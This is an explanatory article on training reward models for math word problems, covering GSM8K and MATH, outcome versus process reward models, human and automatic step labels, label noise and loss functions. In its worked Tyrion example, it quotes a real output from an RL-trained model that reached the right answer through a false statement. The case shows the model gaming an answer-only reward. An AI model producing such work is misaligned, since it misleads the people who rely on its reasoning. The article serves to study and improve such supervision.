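# Reward models trained on human labels as the PPO reward for math word problems

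## What are the parts of the method?

A reward model is a language model that outputs a number instead of text. Researchers train it on examples that people have judged, so that it can score new examples without human labels. Its main use is in reinforcement learning, where a second language model, the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

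The method comes from tasks like summarising an article, where nobody can write down a formula for a good result, so a person has to pick the better summary. For math word problems, a few lines of code can check whether a solution reached the right answer. But the code needs a stored copy of that answer, which a new problem does not have, and it checks only the last number in the solution. A learned score needs no stored answer and can in principle reflect the working as well as the result. Much of the experimental work on word problems has examined whether it does so in practice.

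### The problems

A math word problem describes a situation with quantities in it and asks for a number. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, the dataset used in most of the early experiments. It has about 8,500 problems, written by paid writers, that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team fixed or discarded those where the answers disagreed. A further check on a smaller subset still found disagreement on 1.7% of problems, which Cobbe and colleagues use as their estimate of the share that are broken or ambiguous. The data card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, lists 7,473 training problems and 1,319 for evaluation.

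Each problem comes with a solution in everyday English. In one problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The solution works out 48/2 = 24, then 48 + 24 = 72, and puts the final answer, 72, on its own line after four hash marks. It also repeats each calculation between double angle brackets, which let the model use a calculator. When the model writes a bracketed calculation during testing, a program works out the expression and replaces whatever the model would have put after the equals sign.

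Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) built a harder set from high-school competitions in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. MATH has 12,500 problems, 7,500 of them for training, in seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus, with difficulty graded from 1 to 5. GSM8K answers are all whole numbers, so checking one means matching two strings. MATH answers can be fractions, polynomials or matrices, so each reference solution puts its answer in a marked box, and the checking program has to treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. The best model of 2021 got 6.9% of the problems right, a result that is now out of date. Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) note in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that scoring on MATH doesn't check whether the reasoning is valid. The usual accuracy figure for GSM8K doesn't account for this either.

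### From written solutions to PPO

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the standard recipe as supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. For word problems it helps to count sampling and labelling as stages of their own:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on the written solutions in the training set, so that it learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it yields the starting policy.
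2. Sample many solutions to each training problem from the policy. With some randomness in the sampling, both right and wrong ones turn up.
3. Label the samples. A person, or a program with a human-written answer to compare against, marks which are right, or a person marks which of two is better.
4. Fit the reward model to the labels. It usually starts as a copy of the policy or of the pretrained model, with a small addition that turns its internal state into a score.
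5. Run PPO. The policy writes new solutions, the reward model scores them, and the updates make high-scoring solutions more probable. A KL penalty, a cost measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, discourages drift away from the starting model.

Fine-tuning has to stop early because a reward model needs varied solutions to learn from. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters, its accuracy with a single try kept rising for many passes over the training data, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries peaked within the first few passes and then fell. The model had grown overconfident, and its samples had become less varied. They therefore stopped after two passes.

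The stages need not run strictly in sequence either. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) kept collecting labels during PPO in some of their runs and refitted the reward model 19 times. They expected a reward model fitted to the starting model's samples to become unreliable once the policy wrote quite different text. The extra rounds mattered for summaries but made little difference for simple changes of style.

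A reward model can also be used without PPO. In best-of-N, the policy generates N solutions to a problem, and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the answer, without further training of the policy. In expert iteration, researchers sample many solutions to each training problem, keep the best, fine-tune the policy on those, and repeat. Much of the early evidence about reward models in math comes from these two procedures.

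### One problem, three solutions

Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? Here are three solutions to this GSM8K problem:

- **Solution A:** 2 × 3 = 6 masks a day, and 6 × 2 = 12 masks in two days. Answer: 12.
- **Solution B:** 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. Next, Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", a single day somehow contains two days, and 6 × 2 = 12. Answer: 12.
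- **Solution C:** 2 + 3 = 5 masks a day, and 5 × 2 = 10 masks in two days. Answer: 10.

Solution C is an invented example of a common mistake, but B is real. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) printed it in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* as the output of a 70-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. They chose it because it was bad, so it isn't a typical sample. Both multiplications in B are correct and have calculator marks, but the English around them is false. A student who got the answer wrong would learn nothing from reading B, and no one could find the error by looking at the 12.

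Uesato and colleagues measured two error rates separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems on which the final answer is wrong. Trace error is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. They could compute final-answer error automatically, but trace error required human annotators, who checked 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model.

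Suppose a policy answered three problems with one solution of each kind. Its final-answer error would be one in three. Its trace error would be one in two, because that measure excludes C, whose final answer is wrong. If B had ended in the wrong answer 13, the trace error would fall to zero while the final-answer error rose to two in three, so a low trace error means little without the final-answer error.

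In 2022, annotators found a wrong step in 19.8% of the right-answer solutions from the kind of model that wrote B. The figure is 7.9% if both raters had to object and 31.7% if one was enough. Solutions like B have probably become rarer since then. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports an extremely low rate of mismatch between answer and reasoning for every model it tested on 500 MATH problems. It explains that a math problem has so many possible answers that invalid reasoning seldom reaches the right one. The two results are not directly comparable, because the judge in the later test was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared each solution with a reference. Such a judge might well accept a clumsily worded sentence if the arithmetic behind it is sound.

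### What the labels make of them

The simplest way to grade these solutions is an answer check, in which a program compares the final answer with the stored reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the "outcome reward", which is easy to confuse with the outcome reward model, a learned model with a similar purpose.

People label solutions for correctness or preference. A correctness label marks a whole solution or a single step as correct or incorrect. A preference label records which of two solutions to the same problem a person judged better.

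An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained on whether the final answer is right, and a process reward model (PRM) is trained on whether each step is right. Uesato and colleagues had both kinds give a score after every step. The ORM's score estimates the chance that the solution will end in the right answer, while the PRM's score estimates the chance that the steps so far are correct. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that some authors also use "PRM" for a model that predicts eventual success, but they keep the term for step correctness.

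For Tyrion's masks the grades come out like this:

| | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Training label for an ORM | right | right | wrong |
| Training labels for a PRM, by step | right, right | right, wrong | wrong, wrong |
| Preference label from a careful reader | beats B and C | beats C, loses to A | loses to both |

The second step of C, 5 × 2 = 10, is correct arithmetic, but it uses a wrong number. It counts as wrong because Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to identify the first major mistake, then marked that step and every later one as incorrect.

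The rows differ on B. The answer check and the ORM's training label are the same for B as for A. If the answer check were PPO's only reward, A's wording would get no more reward than B's.

A trained ORM's score for B is harder to predict, because the score need not match the label. On solutions that people had marked step by step, Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that a model can recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer internally to check it. Cobbe and colleagues show one example of the same effect, in which their model gave a low score to a solution with a right answer and a faulty explanation. That score is a mistake according to the training labels, but most teachers would agree with it. So an ORM may well give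 B a low score. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect could be specific to math, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

Only the PRM is trained directly to detect errors like B's false sentence, so its score should stay high after the first step and drop at the second. But it is a learned model and can miss the error.

The preference row assumes the reader goes through the working, since the two final numbers alone give no basis for choosing between A and B. Preferences also show only which solution is better, not whether either is correct. If B is compared only with C, B wins, and the reward model learns to score B above C but gets no signal that anything in B is false.

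Most work on math uses correctness labels, although the method descends from preference learning. Ziegler and colleagues used comparisons because their tasks had no clear right answer and people found it hard to give consistent absolute scores. Math removes the first difficulty and much of the second. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes pairwise preference models as the norm for tuning language models in general, with ORMs as an option for reasoning-heavy tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly distinguishes general reward models, which learn preferences across many tasks, from step-level models, which were developed in math.

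For much of this data, a person wrote the reference answer and a program assigned the label. For example, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reuses the training data of an earlier reward model, AceMath-RM, whose right-or-wrong labels came from an automatic comparison with reference answers. The paper does not assume that a right answer means right steps, and it applies the label only to the end of the solution. Step labels no longer always come from people either. Gadetsky and colleagues list several methods that infer them from final answers, often by sampling many continuations from a given step and checking the answers they reach.

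### Where the pieces come from

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI combined human labels, a reward model and PPO, but did not apply them to math. People chose the best of four continuations of a text, and the team trained a reward model on those choices. They then used PPO with a KL penalty to tune a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. When the goal was to change the style, 5,000 choices were enough for people to prefer the tuned model's text to the original model's 86% of the time.

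Cobbe and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied reward models to word problems two years later, calling them "verifiers". They labeled solutions only by whether they reached the right final answer. For each test problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score (best-of-N with N = 100), without any reinforcement learning. With the full training set, this made a 6-billion-parameter model perform slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

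In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind added human labels on individual steps and compared outcome reward models (ORMs) with process reward models (PRMs). Lambert traces the term "outcome reward model" to their paper. They also used the reward models for reinforcement learning, all of it expert iteration, though later accounts often take it to be PPO. With an ORM, they sampled 96 full solutions per problem and fine-tuned the policy on the one with the highest score. With a PRM, they built each solution one step at a time, sampling 96 candidates for each step and keeping the highest-scoring one, up to a limit of 15 steps. They ran five rounds and kept the best of the five models.

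Expert iteration trains the policy to imitate solutions that it could already produce and that the reward model ranked first, and it discards the low-scoring samples. PPO uses the scores of all the samples, making good solutions more likely and poor ones less likely, and it keeps changing the policy for as long as the score can rise. Low error rates under expert iteration are therefore good evidence that a reward model can identify sound solutions, but weaker evidence that its score would stay reliable under PPO.

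## What do the human labels say, and how reliable are they?

A reward model learns from its labels what a good solution looks like, so mistakes in the labels can end up in the reward that drives PPO. People contribute to the labels for word problems in three ways, which differ in what they cost and what they miss:

| What the person does | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two solutions | Someone reads two solutions for each label | Whether either solution is right |
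| Writes a reference answer | Someone solves each problem once, and a program then labels any number of samples | Bad reasoning that ends in the right number |
| Marks the first wrong step | Someone good at math reads every solution | Anything after the first mistake |

Reference answers are by far the cheapest source of labels. To train an ORM, Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions for each of 7,118 training problems and labelled them, about 680,000 in all, using answers already in GSM8K. They estimated the human input at one to four tokens per question (a token is a word or part of one), compared with hundreds for a full written solution. For their PRM, they had to pay people to read solutions, and they collected 1,560 labelled solutions.

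Finding the first mistake adds less work than it might seem, because a reader with no answer to check against has to find a mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024, *Let's Verify Step by Step*). Most word problems do have a known answer, though, and a program can check solutions against it much more cheaply than human labelers can.

### Marking the first wrong step

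Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, the GSM8K reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a "major mistake", if there was one. They defined a major mistake as a step that contained incorrect information, or that had to be undone to reach a correct solution. The second condition covers steps that contain no false statement but cannot lead to a correct solution. *AutoPRM* (2024) later used almost the same definition to collect human labels on GSM8K and MATH.

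Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the screening test for annotators. Each candidate got four solutions in which three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake, and had to locate that mistake correctly in at least three. The team then had two people label 20% of the training problems and dropped anyone who agreed with the other rater less than 75% of the time. This removed four of the 21 annotators and cut the labelled problems by 21%, from 675 to 530. When the researchers checked the disagreements by hand, they found that these four had typically made errors. They also removed problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous. The final dataset had 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels, a little over six steps per solution.

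To make the most of a small budget, the team collected these labels only on problems where the SFT policy's majority vote (the most common final answer among its samples) was wrong. People labeled three solutions to each problem. The solutions were still a mix of right and wrong, but the PRM's training data leans towards hard problems.

At first the researchers also asked annotators to write a correction of the mistaken step, but they dropped this. Some annotators put the result of a calculation before the calculation, which is hard for a model that writes from left to right. Others changed the solution to follow the reference even when the model was using a different valid method. The team also had no easy way to compute agreement between annotators on the corrections.

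### What 87% agreement is worth

When two people labelled the same training solution, they agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was .915, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Both numbers slightly overstate the raters' reliability, because the team had already used these duplicate labels to remove the worst raters.

For the trace error figures, pairs of raters judged a different set of solutions, all with a right final answer, and decided whether the whole solution was sound. They agreed 87% of the time, which looks nearly as good. But kappa was only .34. The formula explains the gap:

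kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Putting in .34 and .87 and solving for chance agreement gives (.87 − .34) / (1 − .34), or about .80. Chance agreement is this high because most of the solutions are fine. Two raters who each passed a random 89% of the solutions without reading them would agree on .89² + .11² of them, or about 80%, and the real annotators did seven points better. For the first wrong step, the same formula gives chance agreement of only about 6%, because raters choosing among several steps seldom pick the same one by chance.

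When one rater rejected a solution, the other also rejected it only about four times in ten, assuming both raters are equally strict. If each rejects 11% of solutions and they disagree on 13%, then out of 200 solutions both pass about 165, both reject about 9, and they split on the other 26. This estimate fits the published range for the SFT model, whose trace error is 4.8% if both raters must object and 18.0% if one is enough. A difference of a point or two in trace error between models is therefore well within the raters' disagreement.

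One of the disputed solutions shows what can go wrong. Anakin and Locsin catch starfish, sea horses and clownfish, and the problem asks how many fish they caught. The model correctly works out 19 + 13 = 32, leaves an empty line, and gives 32 as the final answer. An annotator marked the empty line as the first major mistake. Uesato and colleagues say they would have passed the solution. (That a starfish isn't a fish would have been a better objection.)

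It was one of five solutions they picked at random to illustrate trace error, and at least one of the others has a real error. In that one, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. The model adds these up to 55 instead of 65, subtracts 55 from 120 to get 65, and then treats 65 as the number sold. The two mistakes cancel out, so the answer is right. Five examples are too few to estimate how many recorded trace errors are the annotator's mistakes.

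The researchers think the kappa is low because a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a fairly clear mistake, while a faulty step in a solution with a right answer can be subtle. If so, the human labels are most reliable on solutions that an answer check would already flag, and least reliable on solutions like B in the Tyrion example, whose mistakes only a careful reader can catch.

### PRM800K

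Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected step labels on a much larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. All the solutions came from one model fine-tuned from GPT-4.

Labelers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contained only calculations that are easy to verify. A positive step also made progress towards the solution. All other steps were negative. Elsewhere the researchers describe neutral as a mark for ambiguity, for example when a step is subtly misleading, so it covers rather different kinds of steps. They liked having this mark because they could wait until they used the reward model to decide whether neutral steps count as good or bad.

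The labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the team didn't want to bias them towards one way of solving the problem. This seems wise, since the 2022 annotators had drifted towards the reference solution when correcting steps.

Labelers worked in two phases. In the first, which produced about 5% of the data, they judged several alternative next steps at each point and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow, and some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labelers stopped at the first negative step.

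In the second phase, the team also chose which solutions people saw. In each of ten rounds, they sampled many solutions per problem, scored them with the current best PRM, and sent labelers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these, so labelling them was more informative than labelling obvious blunders. The team then retrained the PRM on all the latest data before the next round. In a smaller simulation that used a large PRM in place of human labelers, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

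The selection cut the share of solutions ending in the right answer from 85.1% in the first phase to 13.2% in the second. The share of correct steps still rose, from 58.6% to 74.1%, because a long solution can have many correct steps before it goes wrong. PRM800K therefore has comparatively few solutions that reach the right answer, and so few chances to include one like B.

Labelers first had to do 30 problems that researchers had marked themselves, and only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. The team then mixed 10 to 20 more such problems into each round and removed labelers whose work got worse. This screening doesn't give an error rate for the finished labels. Lightman and colleagues report no measure of agreement between labelers comparable to the 2022 kappa figures, and nobody seems to have published an audit of PRM800K since.

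Whether a step counts as wrong also depends on the rubric. Suppose solution C computed 2 + 3 = 5 masks a day and then continued, "no, he changes twice on each of three trips, so that's 6". Under the 2022 protocol, this step is incorrect because it comes after a major mistake. In the second phase of PRM800K, it gets no label because the labeler has already stopped. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) allows a good step to correct an earlier mistake, so this step could be labeled good. Under the same rubric, a step is bad if verifying it would take extensive effort, even if the step is true.

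### Sorting whole solutions into good and bad

*KwaiYiiMath* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 13-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Kuaishou and the reward model used to train it. For each question, the researchers generated several answers, some from SFT models and some from policies already in reinforcement learning, and human annotators helped to sort these into good and bad. The reward model then learned to rank the better answer in a pair above the other. This is at least one exception to the claim by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, that researchers don't train reward models for math on pairwise comparisons because correct answers are available.

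The reward model was meant to judge both the result and the procedure, but Fu and colleagues omit their criteria and collection details "for brevity". It is therefore unclear whether an annotator would have put solution B with the good or the bad answers. If A and B were both labeled good, the labels would provide no basis for ranking A higher. The team also mixed in existing preference data, including Anthropic's comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, which have little to do with arithmetic.

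On a test set of preference pairs, the reward model agreed with the human choice 77.3% of the time in English and 78.5% in Chinese. Two publicly available reward models scored between 54% and 66%, and guessing would give 50%. Without a figure for how often two annotators agreed, we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the reward model's errors and how much from noise in the labels. The team labeled its own test set of 188 Chinese problems more carefully, with three annotators judging each solution and an expert checking their labels. A solution passed if the answer was right and the working was "basically correct".

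### Errors in the reference answers

An answer check can mislabel a solution if the stored answer is wrong. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", which introduced GSM8K, estimated that 1.7% of the dataset's problems were broken or ambiguous, and most later audits found a higher rate.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave 300 GSM8K test problems to several leading models and inspected by hand every problem that at least one model got wrong. They discarded 26 problems as badly written and corrected the answer to one more, 9% in total, although their introduction puts GSM8K's error rate at 5%. In one discarded problem, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and Mr. Sylas then divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". They regard their count as a lower bound, because they would miss an ambiguous problem if every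 model read it the same way as the reference.

*SWI* (2025) describes GSM8K-Platinum, a later version of GSM8K, as a revision of the full test set that corrects wrong labels and removes poorly written questions. GSM8K-Platinum's annotations mark 88 of 997 questions as invalid, according to *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025). In that paper, Truong, Tu and colleagues looked for questions on which performance was not positively correlated with performance on the rest of the test. A psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment reviewed these questions and found 16 more that were invalid. Many of the faulty answer keys treated percentage growth or depreciation as if it were linear.

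Other checks give lower figures. *KisMATH* (2025) compared the answers of OpenAI's o3 with the reference answers on 1,000 random test problems and found 11 wrong reference answers and 9 ambiguous questions, about 2% together. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) identified 18 problems on which Llama 3 70B gave consistent answers that almost never matched the reference, and a manual review found that eight were mislabelled or ambiguous. The audits differ mainly in how strict they are about wording. Outright wrong reference answers seem to make up roughly 1% or less.

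The program that compares answers also makes mistakes, and these can be far more common. Truong and colleagues judged about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions invalid as graded for HELM, a public leaderboard, and 93% of those were grading problems. On a question about the price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". These faults are specific to that grader, and a better one would avoid them.

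All these audits concern test problems, but the labels for a reward model come from training problems. The same process produced both, so the training answers presumably have similar flaws. The resulting label errors would be concentrated in a few problems. If the team samples 96 solutions to a training problem with a wrong reference answer, every correct solution gets the label "wrong", and any solution that makes the same mistake as the reference gets the label "right". At an error rate of 1%, this would affect about 70 of the 7,118 problems and some 6,800 labels.

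Some GSM8K reference solutions reach the correct answer by an incorrect process, according to the annotator manual in *MR-GSM8K* (2023). This doesn't affect checks of the final answer, but it could mislead a policy that imitates the solution or an annotator who uses it as a guide.

### Labelling steps by finishing the solution

Step labels from people are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps automatically from the reference answer. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, Wang, Li and colleagues have a language model finish the solution from that step several times, then compare the answers with the reference. The hard estimate labels the step good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and the soft estimate is the fraction of continuations that do. They labelled about 170,000 solutions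 for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH, with eight continuations per step, and used the hard estimate to train their reward model.

Here is how this might go for three steps from the Tyrion example, where the right answer is 12 masks. The counts are invented.

| Step | Is it right? | Continuations that reach 12 | Hard estimate | Soft estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 × 3 = 6 masks a day | Yes | 7 of 8 | good | 0.875 |
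| B: "there are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 masks | No | 8 of 8 | good | 1 |
| C: 2 + 3 = 5 masks a day | No | 1 of 8 | good | 0.125 |

In C, seven continuations continue from the 5 and end at 10, but one corrects the number to 6 and reaches the right answer, which is enough for the hard estimate to label the wrong step good. The soft estimate handles C much better, but it doesn't help with B, because that step already contains the 12 and a continuation only has to copy it. In this example, B's false sentence gets a higher soft label than A's correct step, because one of A's continuations made a mistake later.

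More continuations make the hard estimate more lenient. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 10% chance of recovering, the chance that at least one of N recovers is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 34% for four continuations, 57% for eight and 81% for sixteen. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they compared the estimate with hand labels for 160 GSM8K steps. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard estimate agreed with the human labels on 86% of steps when N was four, but agreement fell as N grew, which they attributed to false positives. A simpler rule, which marks a step correct if its number matches one in the reference solution, was right 75% of the time.

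The 86% comes from only 160 steps, so it could easily be off by five points in either direction. It is also a raw accuracy, so it has the same weakness as the 87% agreement above. If most of the 160 steps were good, a rule that approved every step would score well.

The soft estimate came closer to the human labels as N increased, but the team found no substantial difference between reward models trained on soft and hard estimates. Zhang and colleagues later used an estimate between the two, based on the KL-penalised objective common in reinforcement learning for language models. They score each continuation r as 1 or 0, average e^(ηr) over 16 continuations, take the logarithm and divide by η, a number they choose. The result is close to the soft estimate when η is small and approaches the hard estimate as η grows. If 2 of 16 continuations recover from C's wrong step, its label is 0.29 with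 η = 2 and 0.79 with η = 10, the values they used for their two datasets. They report gains in best-of-N accuracy over earlier PRMs of about 1% on GSM8K and 2 to 3% on MATH.

### Noise in the automatic labels

A label made this way depends on the completer as well as the step. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a PRM trained on such labels estimates the completer's potential to reach the correct answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. It tested four completers on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions with human step annotations, and found errors in both directions. A completer that is weak on a problem fails even from correct steps, so the labels put the first mistake too early. A strong completer repairs mistakes, so the labels put the first mistake too late, often by only a step or two. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*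 (2026) describes the same two errors, in which wrong steps are labelled correct because of later self-correction and correct steps are labelled wrong because of later failures.

A better completer produces fewer false alarms but also repairs more wrong steps, so it doesn't simply remove the noise. These repairs have probably become a bigger problem since 2023, as newer models have become better at catching their own mistakes.

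Ding and colleagues correct for the completer's ability by dividing the soft estimate by the share of attempts in which the completer solves the problem from scratch, and capping the result at 1. They use this corrected estimate for steps shortly before the first step from which no continuation succeeds, and the hard estimate for other steps. If the completer solves Tyrion's problem seven times in eight, C's wrong first step gets 0.125 / 0.875, or about 0.14, instead of the 1 it got under the hard rule. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which is about problems with images, supports treating such steps with suspicion, because it derives that "good" labels based on only a few successful continuations are the most likely to be unreliable.

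None of these methods would catch Solution B, since every continuation succeeds. Ding and colleagues would not run continuations on it at all. Eight continuations for each step of a ten-step solution comes to 80, so to save computing they run them only on solutions with a wrong final answer. They use right-answer solutions directly as correct examples if the model usually solves the problem, and accept that a few of these will contain errors. The approach still works well by their measures. It raised the score on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1, and with 197,000 automatically labelled samples their PRM did better than one trained on PRM800K.

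It is less clear whether automatic labels are better than human ones in general. Wang and colleagues' automatic labels also beat the human labels in PRM800K, but they suggest this was partly because they had four times as much data and because the PRM800K solutions came from GPT-4, whose output differs from that of the open models they were scoring. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), however, found labels from continuations less effective than either human labels or labels from a language model that judges the steps. It also compared hard and soft labels on up to 3 million examples with eight continuations each. The two did about equally well before the data was filtered, but hard labels were clearly better afterward. One reason it gives is that soft labels score many correct steps below 1, as with step A in the table.

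A model that reads the steps can in principle catch B's "2 days in a day", which no number of continuations will do. Some teams therefore keep only the examples on which such a model and the continuations agree. But *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that recent benchmarks show it is still difficult to locate the first wrong step. The researchers instead use a symbolic checker to construct solutions with a controlled mistake, so the label is known in advance. The likely weakness is that a constructed mistake may not resemble the ones a policy makes by itself.

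*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) departs furthest from human labels. Its teacher is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. The method turns the teacher's confidence in this routing into a score for each step, and the PRM learns to predict that score. Because nobody labels the steps, the PRM learns to score a false step highly if the teacher routes it with high confidence.

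## How is the reward model trained on the labels?

The reward model takes a labelled solution and outputs a score. A loss function measures how badly the score fits the label, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss. Preference labels and correctness labels need different losses, and the choice of loss affects what the score means when PPO uses it as the reward.

### Two loss functions

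A preference label contains a winner but no number. The usual loss for it comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats C) = σ(score of A − score of C), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the preferred solution. In the Tyrion problem, A is the correct solution and C adds 2 and 3 where it should multiply. Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and C at 0.2. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is then σ(1.2 − 0.2), or 73%. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person prefers A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the person prefers C.

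For correctness labels, the training loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats σ(score) as the probability that a solution is right. Solution A's score of 1.2 gives a probability of 0.77, so with the label "right" its loss is −ln 0.77 = 0.26. Solution C's score of 0.2 gives 0.55, so with the label "wrong" its loss is −ln(1 − 0.55) = 0.80.

Now add 5 to both scores:

| | Scores 1.2 and 0.2 | Scores 6.2 and 5.2 |
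|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss, A preferred to C | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Cross-entropy for A, labelled "right" | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| Cross-entropy for C, labelled "wrong" | 0.80 | 5.21 |

Cross-entropy falls almost to zero for A and becomes very large for C, because the model now gives a wrong solution a 99% chance of being right. The pairwise loss stays the same because it depends only on the gap between the scores, so pairwise scores have no natural zero. The zero can also differ between problems, since people only compare solutions to the same problem. You can't tell from a pairwise score of 1.2 whether a solution is right, whereas a cross-entropy score estimates the probability that it is, with an accuracy that depends on the model's calibration.

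The pairwise loss doesn't need human comparisons. Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, paired a correct and an incorrect machine-written solution to the same GSM8K or MATH training problem and treated the correct one as preferred.

It also works on single steps, where it may correct a bias. Across PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. A model that gave every step a 73% chance of being correct, whatever its text, would have an average cross-entropy of 0.58, compared with 0.69 for a model that always output 50%. So a model can lower its cross-entropy by leaning towards approval. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is partly why PRMs approve plausible but wrong steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open PRM from 2025, approved 69.3% of the wrong steps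 in PRMBench, a test of step checking.

They trained that model further on pairs of steps, one right and one wrong, that continue the same partial solution. With 12,000 pairs and the pairwise loss, it approved 61.1% of wrong steps. Their full method, PRISM, lowered this to 47.1% by adding pairs in which a later step from the same solution serves as the wrong next step, and by training on easier pairs before harder ones. With extra data but the old loss, the model still approved 67.0% of wrong steps, so the change of loss seems to have mattered. However, the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. The added pairs also slightly change what counts as wrong. If Solution A began with "6 × 2 = 12", this method would treat the step as wrong, although the arithmetic is true, because the 6 has not been derived yet.

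### Getting a number out of a language model

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Its final layer converts the hidden state into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next. Researchers get a reward from such a model in two main ways.

One way to get a score from a language model is to add a small output layer, or head, that converts a hidden state into a single number. Nath and colleagues applied either a linear layer or a small neural network to the last token's hidden state. The model reads from left to right, so only that hidden state depends on the whole solution. Cobbe and colleagues used an even smaller head, with only two parameters. They reserved a special token in the vocabulary, multiplied its logit by one learned number and added another. The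 model could still use its other logits to predict text.

The other way adds no new parts to the language model. Uesato and colleagues trained their reward models to predict the word "correct" or "incorrect" as the next token after each step. Lightman and colleagues did the same with positive, negative and neutral labels. If only two tokens are possible, the probability of "correct" is σ(logit of "correct" − logit of "incorrect"), so logits of 2.0 and 0.8 give 0.77, as with A's score above. The loss is then ordinary binary cross-entropy. Standard language-model software can train such a model, and one pass over a solution scores every step.

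Zhang and colleagues compared a PRM that predicted a plus sign after each step with one that output a score directly. Predicting the plus sign gave better best-of-N accuracy, especially on MATH. But for direct scoring, they split each solution into separate examples, one per step, which they suspect made learning harder. The result may therefore be due to the data format rather than the output layer.

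### From the first mistake to a label for every step

An annotator marks at most one step in a solution, but training a PRM requires a label for every step. The 2022 rule labels the first major mistake and every later step as incorrect. A five-step solution with its first major mistake in step 3 is therefore labeled correct, correct, incorrect, incorrect, incorrect. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) still uses this rule to turn the first-error marks in ProcessBench into step labels.

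The training program places each label at the last token of its step. An ORM instead gets the same label throughout a solution, based on the final answer. Solution B illustrates the difference because it reaches 12 through the false statement that there are two days in a day. A model might output 0.95 after B's first step and 0.30 after the false step.

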